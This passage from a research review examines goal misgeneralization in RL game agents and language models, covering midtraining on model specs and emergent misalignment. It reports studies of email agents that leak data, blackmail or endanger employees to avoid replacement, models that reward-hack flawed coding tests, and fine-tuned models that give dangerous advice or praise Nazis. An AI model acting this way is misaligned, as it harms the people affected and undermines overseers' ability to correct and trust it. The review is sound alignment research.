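In the maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Another version rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location couldn't be a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the line blocked its way to the gem. This is goal misgeneralization only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things,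 and the training reward was consistent with either goal.

In the third game, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

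### Which proxy an agent learns

The maze agent's preference for yellow gems over red lines may not be due to colour being simpler than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining an agent by the same procedure but with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, could change its preferences.

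The prior over goals in such a network may therefore have little to do with which goal seems simple or sensible to a person. It can still favour one goal consistently, though. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds, so "go right" seems to have a real advantage over "get the coin".

A single agent may have learned more than one proxy. The coin agent's network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, and both take their input from the same image-processing layers. When Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The critic seemed to respond to the wall that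 the coin had always been next to.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the actor had the same proxy as the critic. If it did, the agent should have stopped at the wall. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, continuing to the right although the critic's estimates were falling. The same rewards had produced different proxies in the actor and the critic, two parts of one network. The worked model's assumption that training gives each agent one goal is too simple even for this game.

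### How much variety in training it takes

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 200 million training steps include at least 200,000 episodes, and 2% of those is 4,000. In the worked model, only 20 or 30 proxy-distinguishing episodes were enough to pick one goal out of a million. Langosco and colleagues didn't try shares between zero and 2%, so fewer than 4,000 such episodes might have been enough in CoinRun.

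Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it then went for coins anywhere in the level. Maze agents needed much more variety in the cheese's position. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, enlarging the region for each successive agent. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

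The layout of the games might explain the difference. An agent that runs right and grabs any coin it meets will do well wherever the coin is, because the coin always lies between the start and the end. A mouse that heads for the upper right and then looks for cheese may never come near cheese in the lower left. Widening the region rules out "go to the exact corner", but "search the upper right" still earns full reward.

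A proxy can also persist when pursuing it reduces reward, as long as the loss in training is small. Shah and colleagues studied this with the game of apples, shields and monsters. They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. An apple earned a point and a shield earned nothing, so agents could in principle have learned from the rewards that shields were only a means to an end. But monsters were present for nearly all of the first 25 steps, so agents trained only on those steps lost little by always favouring shields. Doing the same in the longer tests meant they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100 steps had seen enough monster-free play to behave almost exactly like those trained on 200.

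In another of their games, the agent itself created the situation that exposed its proxy. It earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and new trees grew faster when more were left standing. The agent kept learning throughout, and while it was still bad at chopping, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent never recovered, because further training can't correct a proxy if the damage is permanent.

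### Why rare levels may not be enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* models mathematically how proxies can persist through training even though some training levels count against them. It scales the total reward for each level to between 0 and 1. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score on the intended goal. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

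Training rarely finds the very best policy, so the paper assumes that it may produce any policy whose average score is within ε of the maximum. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and does badly by the intended goal. Writing V for the average score on the intended goal and V\* for the highest possible average, this policy π satisfies

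$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi)\ge V^*_{\text{train}}-\alpha,\qquad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)<V^*_{\text{deploy}}-\beta C.$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. In training, the policy loses at most 1 on each of the share α of levels that are distinguishing, and nothing on the rest. In deployment, it loses more than C on each of the share β of levels that are distinguishing. If 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 per level on average in training and more than 0.5 in deployment.

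Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, this shows that a bad result is possible, but not how likely it is. It also differs from the worked model because the share of distinguishing episodes matters. When a learner roughly maximizes its average score, that share limits how much it can lose by pursuing the proxy. For a Bayesian learner, 20 distinguishing episodes provide the same evidence whether they come with a thousand uninformative episodes or a million.

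### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The paper's remedy is to stop averaging over a fixed mix of levels. An agent's regret in a level θ is how far it falls short of the best possible score there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax expected regret training searches for the policy with the smallest regret on its worst-case mix of levels. It works as if an adversary chose the levels. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, the adversary chooses levels where the cheese is elsewhere until the agent changes its behavior.

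By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimum for this objective scores within ε of the best possible policy in deployment. Because the policy can observe the whole level, one policy could in principle be best in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment. The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level or the adversary is imperfect, and it doesn't cover levels that the adversary cannot choose.

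The experiments used three maze games on small grids. In training, the cheese was usually in a corner in one game and usually on a dish in another. The third game was a version of keys and chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with zero and 100% for comparison. Standard training drew levels at random from this mix. Two other methods stored levels in which the agent seemed to have high regret and trained on those. One could only replay levels it had already drawn, while the other, ACCEL, also made small random changes to them.

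With standard training, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of all levels in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares.

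These methods worked better when they could estimate regret more accurately. ACCEL was robust in all three games, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000, when a graph algorithm computed the best possible score in each level. In practice, developers would usually have to estimate that score from the agent's best past attempts. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training in keys and chests. The agent was unlikely to score well by chance where chests were scarce, so the estimate probably understated its regret. When the training mix had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create them.

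The exact scores provide information about the intended goal, since computing them requires a program that can already solve each level for that goal. Such a program exists for mazes, but nothing comparable exists for most tasks that developers give to language-model agents.

### What the games test

These experiments mostly support the underdetermination argument. The agents received plenty of correct reward, but little or none of it distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, and they often learned the proxy. Adding more levels that distinguished the two usually fixed the problem, as the argument predicts.

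The games provide much less evidence about thin goals, because these agents had no pretrained concepts for a goal to point to. Both sides would expect them to fail as they did. Someone who accepts the pointer argument can reply that the coin agent failed because nothing had taught it to treat the coin as a separate thing, and that pretraining would have done so.

The game with apples and shields is some evidence against this reply. Shah and colleagues gave the agent its view of the grid in four separate layers, one each for itself, the monsters, the shields and the apples. So it didn't have to learn to tell a shield from an apple, but it still learned a goal that mixed them. Having the right features was not enough when the rewards barely favoured the intended goal. A pretrained model would know more, including what shields are for, and that knowledge might have led it to learn the intended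 goal.

The agent that followed an "anti-expert" into penalties is closer to the arrangement in language models because it learned partly from prediction. The correct order of the spheres changed between episodes, and the expert partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also learned to remember the route. Separately from the reward, it was trained to predict its partner's position. It wasn't rewarded for following, but knowing exactly where the partner was may have made "follow the partner" an easy goal to learn. If so, better knowledge strengthened a proxy in this small case, but Shah and colleagues don't report an agent trained without the prediction signal, so we can't tell how much that signal mattered.

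### Bringing in concepts from outside

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct a coin agent with very little extra information about its goal, using the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, a proprietary method from Aligned AI, where Armstrong worked. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in other places, without receiving any reward, and recorded what it saw in the first 50 steps. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the right one. After another 100,000 steps of training on the coin candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. A version that pursued the average of both candidates, with no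 human choice, got it in 65.42%.

The person's choice supplied one bit, so the result resembles the pointer argument, in which a few bits are enough once the right candidate is available. But finding the candidates took most of the effort, and it required images from levels where the coin and the end of the level were apart. An agent that first meets such a level after deployment would have had no such images to learn from beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues also didn't train an agent on the real reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how much of the original failure remained at 71.70%. The algorithm's developers reported a similar result with images of faces, in which every smiling face came with a red bar and every frowning face with a blue one. The algorithm separated expression from colour, even though colour is much easier to learn.

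A language model can supply the missing concept instead. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a maze agent for 50 million steps with the cheese near the upper right corner. They showed GPT-4 some of the agent's routes and asked how the agent's goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. Next they ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had GPT-4 choose between two routes in each of 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model to predict its choices. They trained the agent for its last 25 million steps in the original mazes, using this reward model instead of the original reward.

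They repeated this for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. The agent's test reward was higher than with ordinary training for seven sizes and about the same for the other three. GPT-4 was right 77% of the time when judging whether a route reached the cheese, where guessing would have given 50%, and it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. The improvement is less certain than it looks, because they seem to have trained only one agent of each kind per size, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a change of seed alone can alter what a maze agent prefers.

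The prompt told GPT-4 that the mouse should get to the cheese, so GPT-4 didn't have to infer the intended goal from reward. It contributed by recognizing that goal in mazes the agent hadn't trained on. The method brought no improvement when the cheese was always in exactly the same corner, because the agent was still training in mazes where reaching the cheese meant reaching the corner, and no reward model could have rewarded one without the other. The pointer argument concerns concepts in the agent itself, but here the concept was in GPT-4, the supervisor.

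Testing that argument in a small agent would require varying what the agent knows while keeping the reward the same. One could train some networks to predict video of many levels, leave others untrained, give them all the usual CoinRun reward, and compare how often the competent ones ignore the coin. No published experiment of this kind seems to exist. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions a 2023 master's thesis by Giulio Starace that tried to bias agents towards the intended goal by describing the task to them in natural language, which at least puts the outside concept into the agent's input. Brown and Young varied their agents' earlier training, but that training also used reward, so it gave the agents a goal as well as knowledge of the maze. Nearly all the evidence on agents whose concepts come from prediction is from language models.

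## Evidence from language models fine-tuned on ambiguous data

In a close counterpart to the coin experiment, researchers fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples that fit two rules equally well, then test it on cases where the rules give different answers. The model's answers show which rule was easier to learn. Unlike the coin agent, the model may already have concepts for both rules before fine-tuning, so the experiment directly tests how much those concepts help.

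### Early studies of surface rules and grammar

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied this design to RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. In one of their 20 tasks, every training sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while every sentence labeled 0 had neither feature. Each test sentence had only one of the two features. They pretrained twelve models on 1 million to 1 billion words each and compared them with the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

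Separate tests with unambiguous data showed that most of the models could learn either kind of rule on its own. But when the data was ambiguous, models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule, such as checking for "the". Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words followed the grammatical rule instead with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface rule.

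Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that favoured the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words needed somewhere between 10 and 30 such sentences to switch to that rule, and models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed somewhere between 30 and 100. Models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. More pretraining therefore made up for less evidence in fine-tuning, as a higher prior does in the worked model. This favours the pointer argument, but most of the models could represent the grammatical features long before they tended to use them, so having a concept isn't enough to make training select it.

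*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that two factors predict which feature a fine-tuned model will rely on. These are how easily a simple classifier can extract the feature from the pretrained network, measured in bits, and how much of the fine-tuning data counts for or against the feature. Models tended to rely on an easily extracted feature even when a harder one predicted the labels better. Extractability may be the closest thing anyone has measured to the length of a pointer, although it concerns how easily a model can detect a feature, not how easily the feature can become a goal.

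Post-training can change these preferences too. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) compares how the original GPT-3 and an instruction-tuned version respond to ambiguous examples in their prompts. When the task was to judge how two sentences relate, the original tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version tended to rely on whether one sentence followed from the other, perhaps because its training had included similar tasks.

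In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknowns whose values it had to request. When given expressions with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar failure in a much newer model. After researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on examples in which it asked for clarification of unclear questions, it began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the dataset was equally consistent with "always ask" and "ask when the question is unclear".

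### Choosing the generalization in advance

A model spec is a document that describes how developers want a model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used specs to control how a model generalizes from ambiguous data. They generated varied texts discussing a spec, trained a model to predict those texts, and then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted.

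Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used demonstration conversations in which the assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or no wider value. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another by American values, and midtrained a Llama 3.1-8B base model on each. They then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations. The first model preferred more affordable items in areas the conversations hadn't covered, such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

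The midtraining texts produced only part of the effect. When Li and colleagues followed the same midtraining with general instruction data instead of the cheese conversations, the models showed the values less strongly on new topics. The conversations seem to have made each model act on a value that midtraining had already made prominent, which is roughly how a little goal data would work according to the pointer argument.

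The experiment also supports the underdetermination argument, because identical fine-tuning data led to different values. If the developers had wanted affordability, the model with the American spec would clearly have learned the wrong goal from correct examples. But midtraining gave an unusually strong hint, since it explained the preferences that later appeared in fine-tuning. Ordinary pretraining text rarely explains what a developer's future training data are supposed to teach, so the result doesn't show which goal the prior from ordinary pretraining would favour.

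### From cheese to an agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues then tested behaviour that matters more for safety. In the tests, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. They call such behaviour agentic misalignment. The spec explained how fear of termination can undermine good judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short chats, unlike the long tasks with tools in the tests.

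Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced the average rate of misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned baseline models without midtraining, on demonstrations that included written-out reasoning. The baseline rates were 48% for Qwen2.5-32B and 14% for Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone therefore produced most of the improvement, and midtraining halved the remaining rate.

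Midtraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Li and colleagues kept the midtraining at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B did about as well on 40 times less fine-tuning data. Qwen3-32B needed 60 times less when the demonstrations had no written-out reasoning and 10 times less when they did.

With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misalignment with or without midtraining. The test had become too easy to show any remaining difference, and Li and colleagues suggest that midtraining might add little to very extensive training on reasoning. If the demonstrations had fitted the good and bad generalizations equally well, adding more of them couldn't have closed the gap, so they probably contained some evidence of what the developers intended. This experiment therefore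 tests whether midtraining reduces the amount of such evidence a model needs, whereas the cheese experiment provided none.

The content of the spec mattered as well. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with one that also explained the values behind the rules and one that split the rules into many subrules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, explaining the values cut the rate of such reinterpretation from 20% to 2%, while adding subrules cut it to 12%. In Qwen3-32B, explanations cut the rate from 6% to 0%, and subrules cut it to 2%. A short rule can have several readings even for a model with a rich world model, and an explanation can exclude some of them.

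A model might learn from such texts what its developers want to see without adopting it as a goal. This seems more likely if the model has already learned that it is a particular AI system in training. The cheese experiment midtrained a base model, before chat training had given it that identity, but the Qwen models in the agentic tests had already had chat training. Even a model that was midtrained as a base model might later recognize the texts as synthetic if it became capable enough.

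### Texts about good and bad AI systems

Developers could also try to improve a model's prior without explaining a particular set of demonstrations. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its pretraining data portray AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the data was synthetic text about AI systems, including news articles, research papers and science fiction in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly.

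Tice and colleagues tested the models on questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful for aims such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. On the questions they had used to generate the synthetic texts, an ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding texts about well-behaved AI systems to the training data reduced this to 9%, and adding texts about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. On questions with no corresponding texts, the texts about well-behaved systems reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, so the models hadn't merely memorized answers. The texts about badly behaved systems made no difference on those questions. Removing most discussion of AI from the data reduced the rate less than adding texts about well-behaved systems did, to 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the second.

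Part of the effect survived post-training with demonstrations and preferences between answers. When the prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which makes it doubtful that models simply imitate the AI systems in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

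Good examples gave similar results when they came late in training. A model that received 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of its training before post-training ended up at about 15% misalignment, compared with 13% when they appeared throughout. But Tice and colleagues tested only short multiple-choice questions, trained one model per condition, and used no reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They left open whether the effect would hold in a stronger model with more realistic training.

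In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of this on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' texts about well-behaved AI systems (about 340 million tokens) and a second copy on the same number of texts about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received demonstrations and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or amplified the effect of the texts.

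On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but they differed less than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, and all three chose well more often. On most of the chat tests, the models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. The model trained on good examples resorted to blackmail less in one scenario, while the one trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained without such texts. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on texts about alignment of any kind may have mattered more than how the AI systems in those texts behaved.

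The three models' average scores didn't differ significantly on agentic tests, which included opportunities to break rules covertly and to cheat on impossible coding tasks. This counts seriously against the claim that more favourable texts produce a better agent. It is weaker evidence on whether texts can settle an ambiguity in later goal training, because the experiment's later training didn't demonstrate or reward the values in the texts.

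### A few examples that point the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) returned to the ambiguous design with larger models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a setting in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run, either by picking the most profitable one or by following a charter of seven rules. Because the setting is fictional, ordinary pretraining should have taught the models little about it. They midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on texts about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on texts about dispatchers who maximize profit.

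They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice of ship. When the motives later led to different choices, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a far larger model, with both copies given the same test.

When 164 of the examples, or 2%, were replaced with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. Midtraining had used 190 million tokens, several thousand times as many as the conflicting examples contained.

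On the worked model's assumptions, this result is roughly what we should expect, though Baines and colleagues regard it as evidence that midtraining is brittle. Only the 164 conflicting examples provide evidence about which motive is right. At one bit each, they could overcome an initial advantage of about 10^49 to 1. They also directly demonstrated what to do when the motives conflict, and the motives conflicted in every test case. Given this, it is more surprising that the profit model still chose profit nearly half the time.

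If the developers want the model to maximize profit and midtraining has favoured the charter, 164 good examples fix most of the problem. If they want it to follow the charter, those same examples are mistakes in the training data, and learning from them is a specification failure.

The change was also hard to detect by talking to the model. After fine-tuning with the conflicting examples, the charter model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. But as the ship that complied with the charter became more expensive, the model chose it much less often, whereas the charter model trained without those examples kept choosing it.

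Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could extend a goal beyond its demonstrations. They fine-tuned models on clear examples of five of the charter's rules and covered the other two only in midtraining. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain shrank when they replaced midtraining texts that showed models obeying the two rules with texts that only described models obeying them. Some of the apparent generalization from a description may therefore be learning from examples in the midtraining texts.

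### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues found large effects from midtraining and OpenAI didn't, probably because of the training that followed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on demonstrations of the behaviour that the midtraining texts had explained, so the model could use the texts to interpret the demonstrations. OpenAI's later training on mathematics and coding included no such demonstrations. The closest equivalent in Li and colleagues' experiments, midtraining without the matching demonstrations, also worked much less well. The amount of midtraining doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues used for their agentic tests.

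Later training can also erase the effects of midtraining. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a Llama model trained on about 3,000 texts linking AI systems with compassion scored 77% on a test of concern for animals, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first model learned from about 27 times as many tokens. Its advantage was gone after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. OpenAI's reasoning training could have had a similar effect, though the smaller differences in OpenAI's results on tests far from the midtraining texts may also mean that the texts never affected behaviour on those tests.

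The texts also differed in content. Tice and colleagues' texts, which OpenAI used, told stories about many fictional AI systems, while Li and colleagues' texts discussed principles for the model and the reasons for them. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote about Gemini itself but got no positive result for weeks. Their early models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The version that worked best began with a document that explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them. Midtraining then improved results on most of their safety tests. They didn't test each change separately, so the fuller document may not have caused the improvement.

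Texts may also create a new association more easily than they replace an old one. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on about 56,000 texts that presented reward hacking (also called specification gaming) as acceptable and useful to developers. The model endorsed this view even under hostile questioning, but it still became broadly misaligned when reinforcement learning later taught it to exploit flawed coding tests (emergent misalignment). In a separate experiment, models trained on texts linking reward hacking to particular ethical stances did adopt those stances when they learned to hack. The paper concludes that the texts could add a new link but couldn't reliably break the existing one between hacking and bad behaviour.

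This fits the cheese and trading experiments, in which the links were mostly new. It fits Li and colleagues' agentic results less well, since the Qwen models already tended to take harmful actions to protect themselves and midtraining helped to change that. The demonstrations may explain this result, because they gave the models direct practice in acting on the new principles. By contrast, Jose and Stastny's reinforcement learning rewarded behaviour that the model already associated with being bad.

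### Why demonstrations are only an analogy for reward

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on demonstrations, so it applies to goals learned from reward only by analogy. Demonstrations and rewards can both leave the goal ambiguous, but a demonstration gives the model an answer to imitate, while policy-gradient training can reinforce only answers the model already produces. The two methods could therefore give the same pretrained model different goals.

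Cruz and colleagues tested whether Lovering and colleagues' findings also hold when models are trained on reward. They used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively if it didn't. They paired the target with a spurious feature. In one task, the target was a rating above six out of ten and the spurious feature was the word "review". When the two features always occurred together in training, models earned more reward on prompts with only one of them if the target was relatively easy to extract.

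With the easiest target, the model learned the right rule without any distinguishing examples. For three harder targets, between 1% and 50% of the training prompts had to contain the spurious feature without the target feature before the model stopped being misled. Even then, it often failed on prompts with only the target feature, a kind of prompt that never appeared in training, so evidence against one proxy didn't necessarily lead it to the intended rule. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which training failed to produce a good policy and studied only one spurious feature at a time.

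Baines and colleagues compared demonstrations with reward more directly, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. After ambiguous demonstrations, midtraining on the charter increased charter-following choices by 34%. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task, without written-out reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and the models with and without charter midtraining both came to prefer profit. The reward can't have favoured profit, since both motives led to the same choice of ship in training. Finding the cheapest ship may be easier than checking seven rules, and that ease may have outweighed what the model had learned in midtraining.

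When the model could reason before choosing, midtraining on the charter made it moderately more likely to follow the charter, and 256 steps of reinforcement learning slightly reduced this effect. In its written reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in midtraining, but then chose the more profitable ship. Its choices followed profit even though it had kept the concept of the charter and the reward had not penalized acting on it.

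## Evidence from narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

In the cheese and trading experiments, researchers chose the candidate rules in advance and tested which one a model had learned, but emergent misalignment was discovered when a model learned a rule nobody had planned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding tasks in which the assistant always supplied code with security flaws and gave no warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code.

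The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it.

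*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the same effect from bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. All of these datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did. The paper also cites work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. They produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix.

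A set of bad medical answers fits both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful", so the training data are ambiguous in the same way as in goal misgeneralization. This isn't goal misgeneralization, though, because the training examples are themselves harmful.

### Why training finds the broad rule

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, investigated why models don't learn only the narrow task. They needed a model that had done so for comparison, but it was hard to train. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions, but also misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't confine the bad answers to medicine. With five good examples for every bad one, the model still became broadly misaligned. With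 twelve, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was to penalize changes outside medicine directly. Training minimized

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{chat}}).$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the harmful medical answers. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the model for moving away from the original chat model on other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A model trained with too small a penalty could also give no misaligned answers to the general questions, but it had learned a weakened form of the broad rule, and misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up its fine-tuned parameters.

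Soligo and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions of three sizes: a rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter and a steering vector, which is a single list of numbers added to the network's activity at one layer. They made two main measurements:

- *Efficiency* is how well a solution fits the bad medical advice for the size of the change it makes to the network. The researchers scaled each solution up and down and measured the loss at each size. The general solutions reached a lower loss than the narrow ones, typically with a smaller change.
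- *Stability* is how well a solution withstands noise. The researchers replaced the trained parameters x with

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y,$$

where y is noise at right angles to x and ε sets its amount. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solutions.

They also took models that had learned the narrow rule, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vectors and the adapters went back to the general solution.

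Surprisingly, a broad rule fits the narrow data better than a narrow rule does. This could be because a model with the narrow rule has to recognize a medical question before it gives a harmful answer. When it fails to, it gives the harmful answer in the data a very low probability, which raises the loss sharply. A model that is always harmful can't make this mistake. However, language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so it isn't clear why they would fail often enough to matter. The way the researchers made the data could also explain part of the result. They instructed GPT-4o to write subtly harmful answers, and a general disposition to cause harm may be the simplest summary of what it wrote.

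In another measurement, the general solution altered the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did, for changes of the same size. Soligo and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining made general misalignment an important concept. But Soligo acknowledges in slides on the work that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that the team ran no pretraining experiments and didn't test whether the measures predict how other models generalize.

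Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions without using a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the updates. No schedule led to much better behaviour on general questions without raising the training loss. This supports the claim that ordinary training tends to produce the broad rule, although they tested only one model and one dataset.

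### How the result bears on the two arguments

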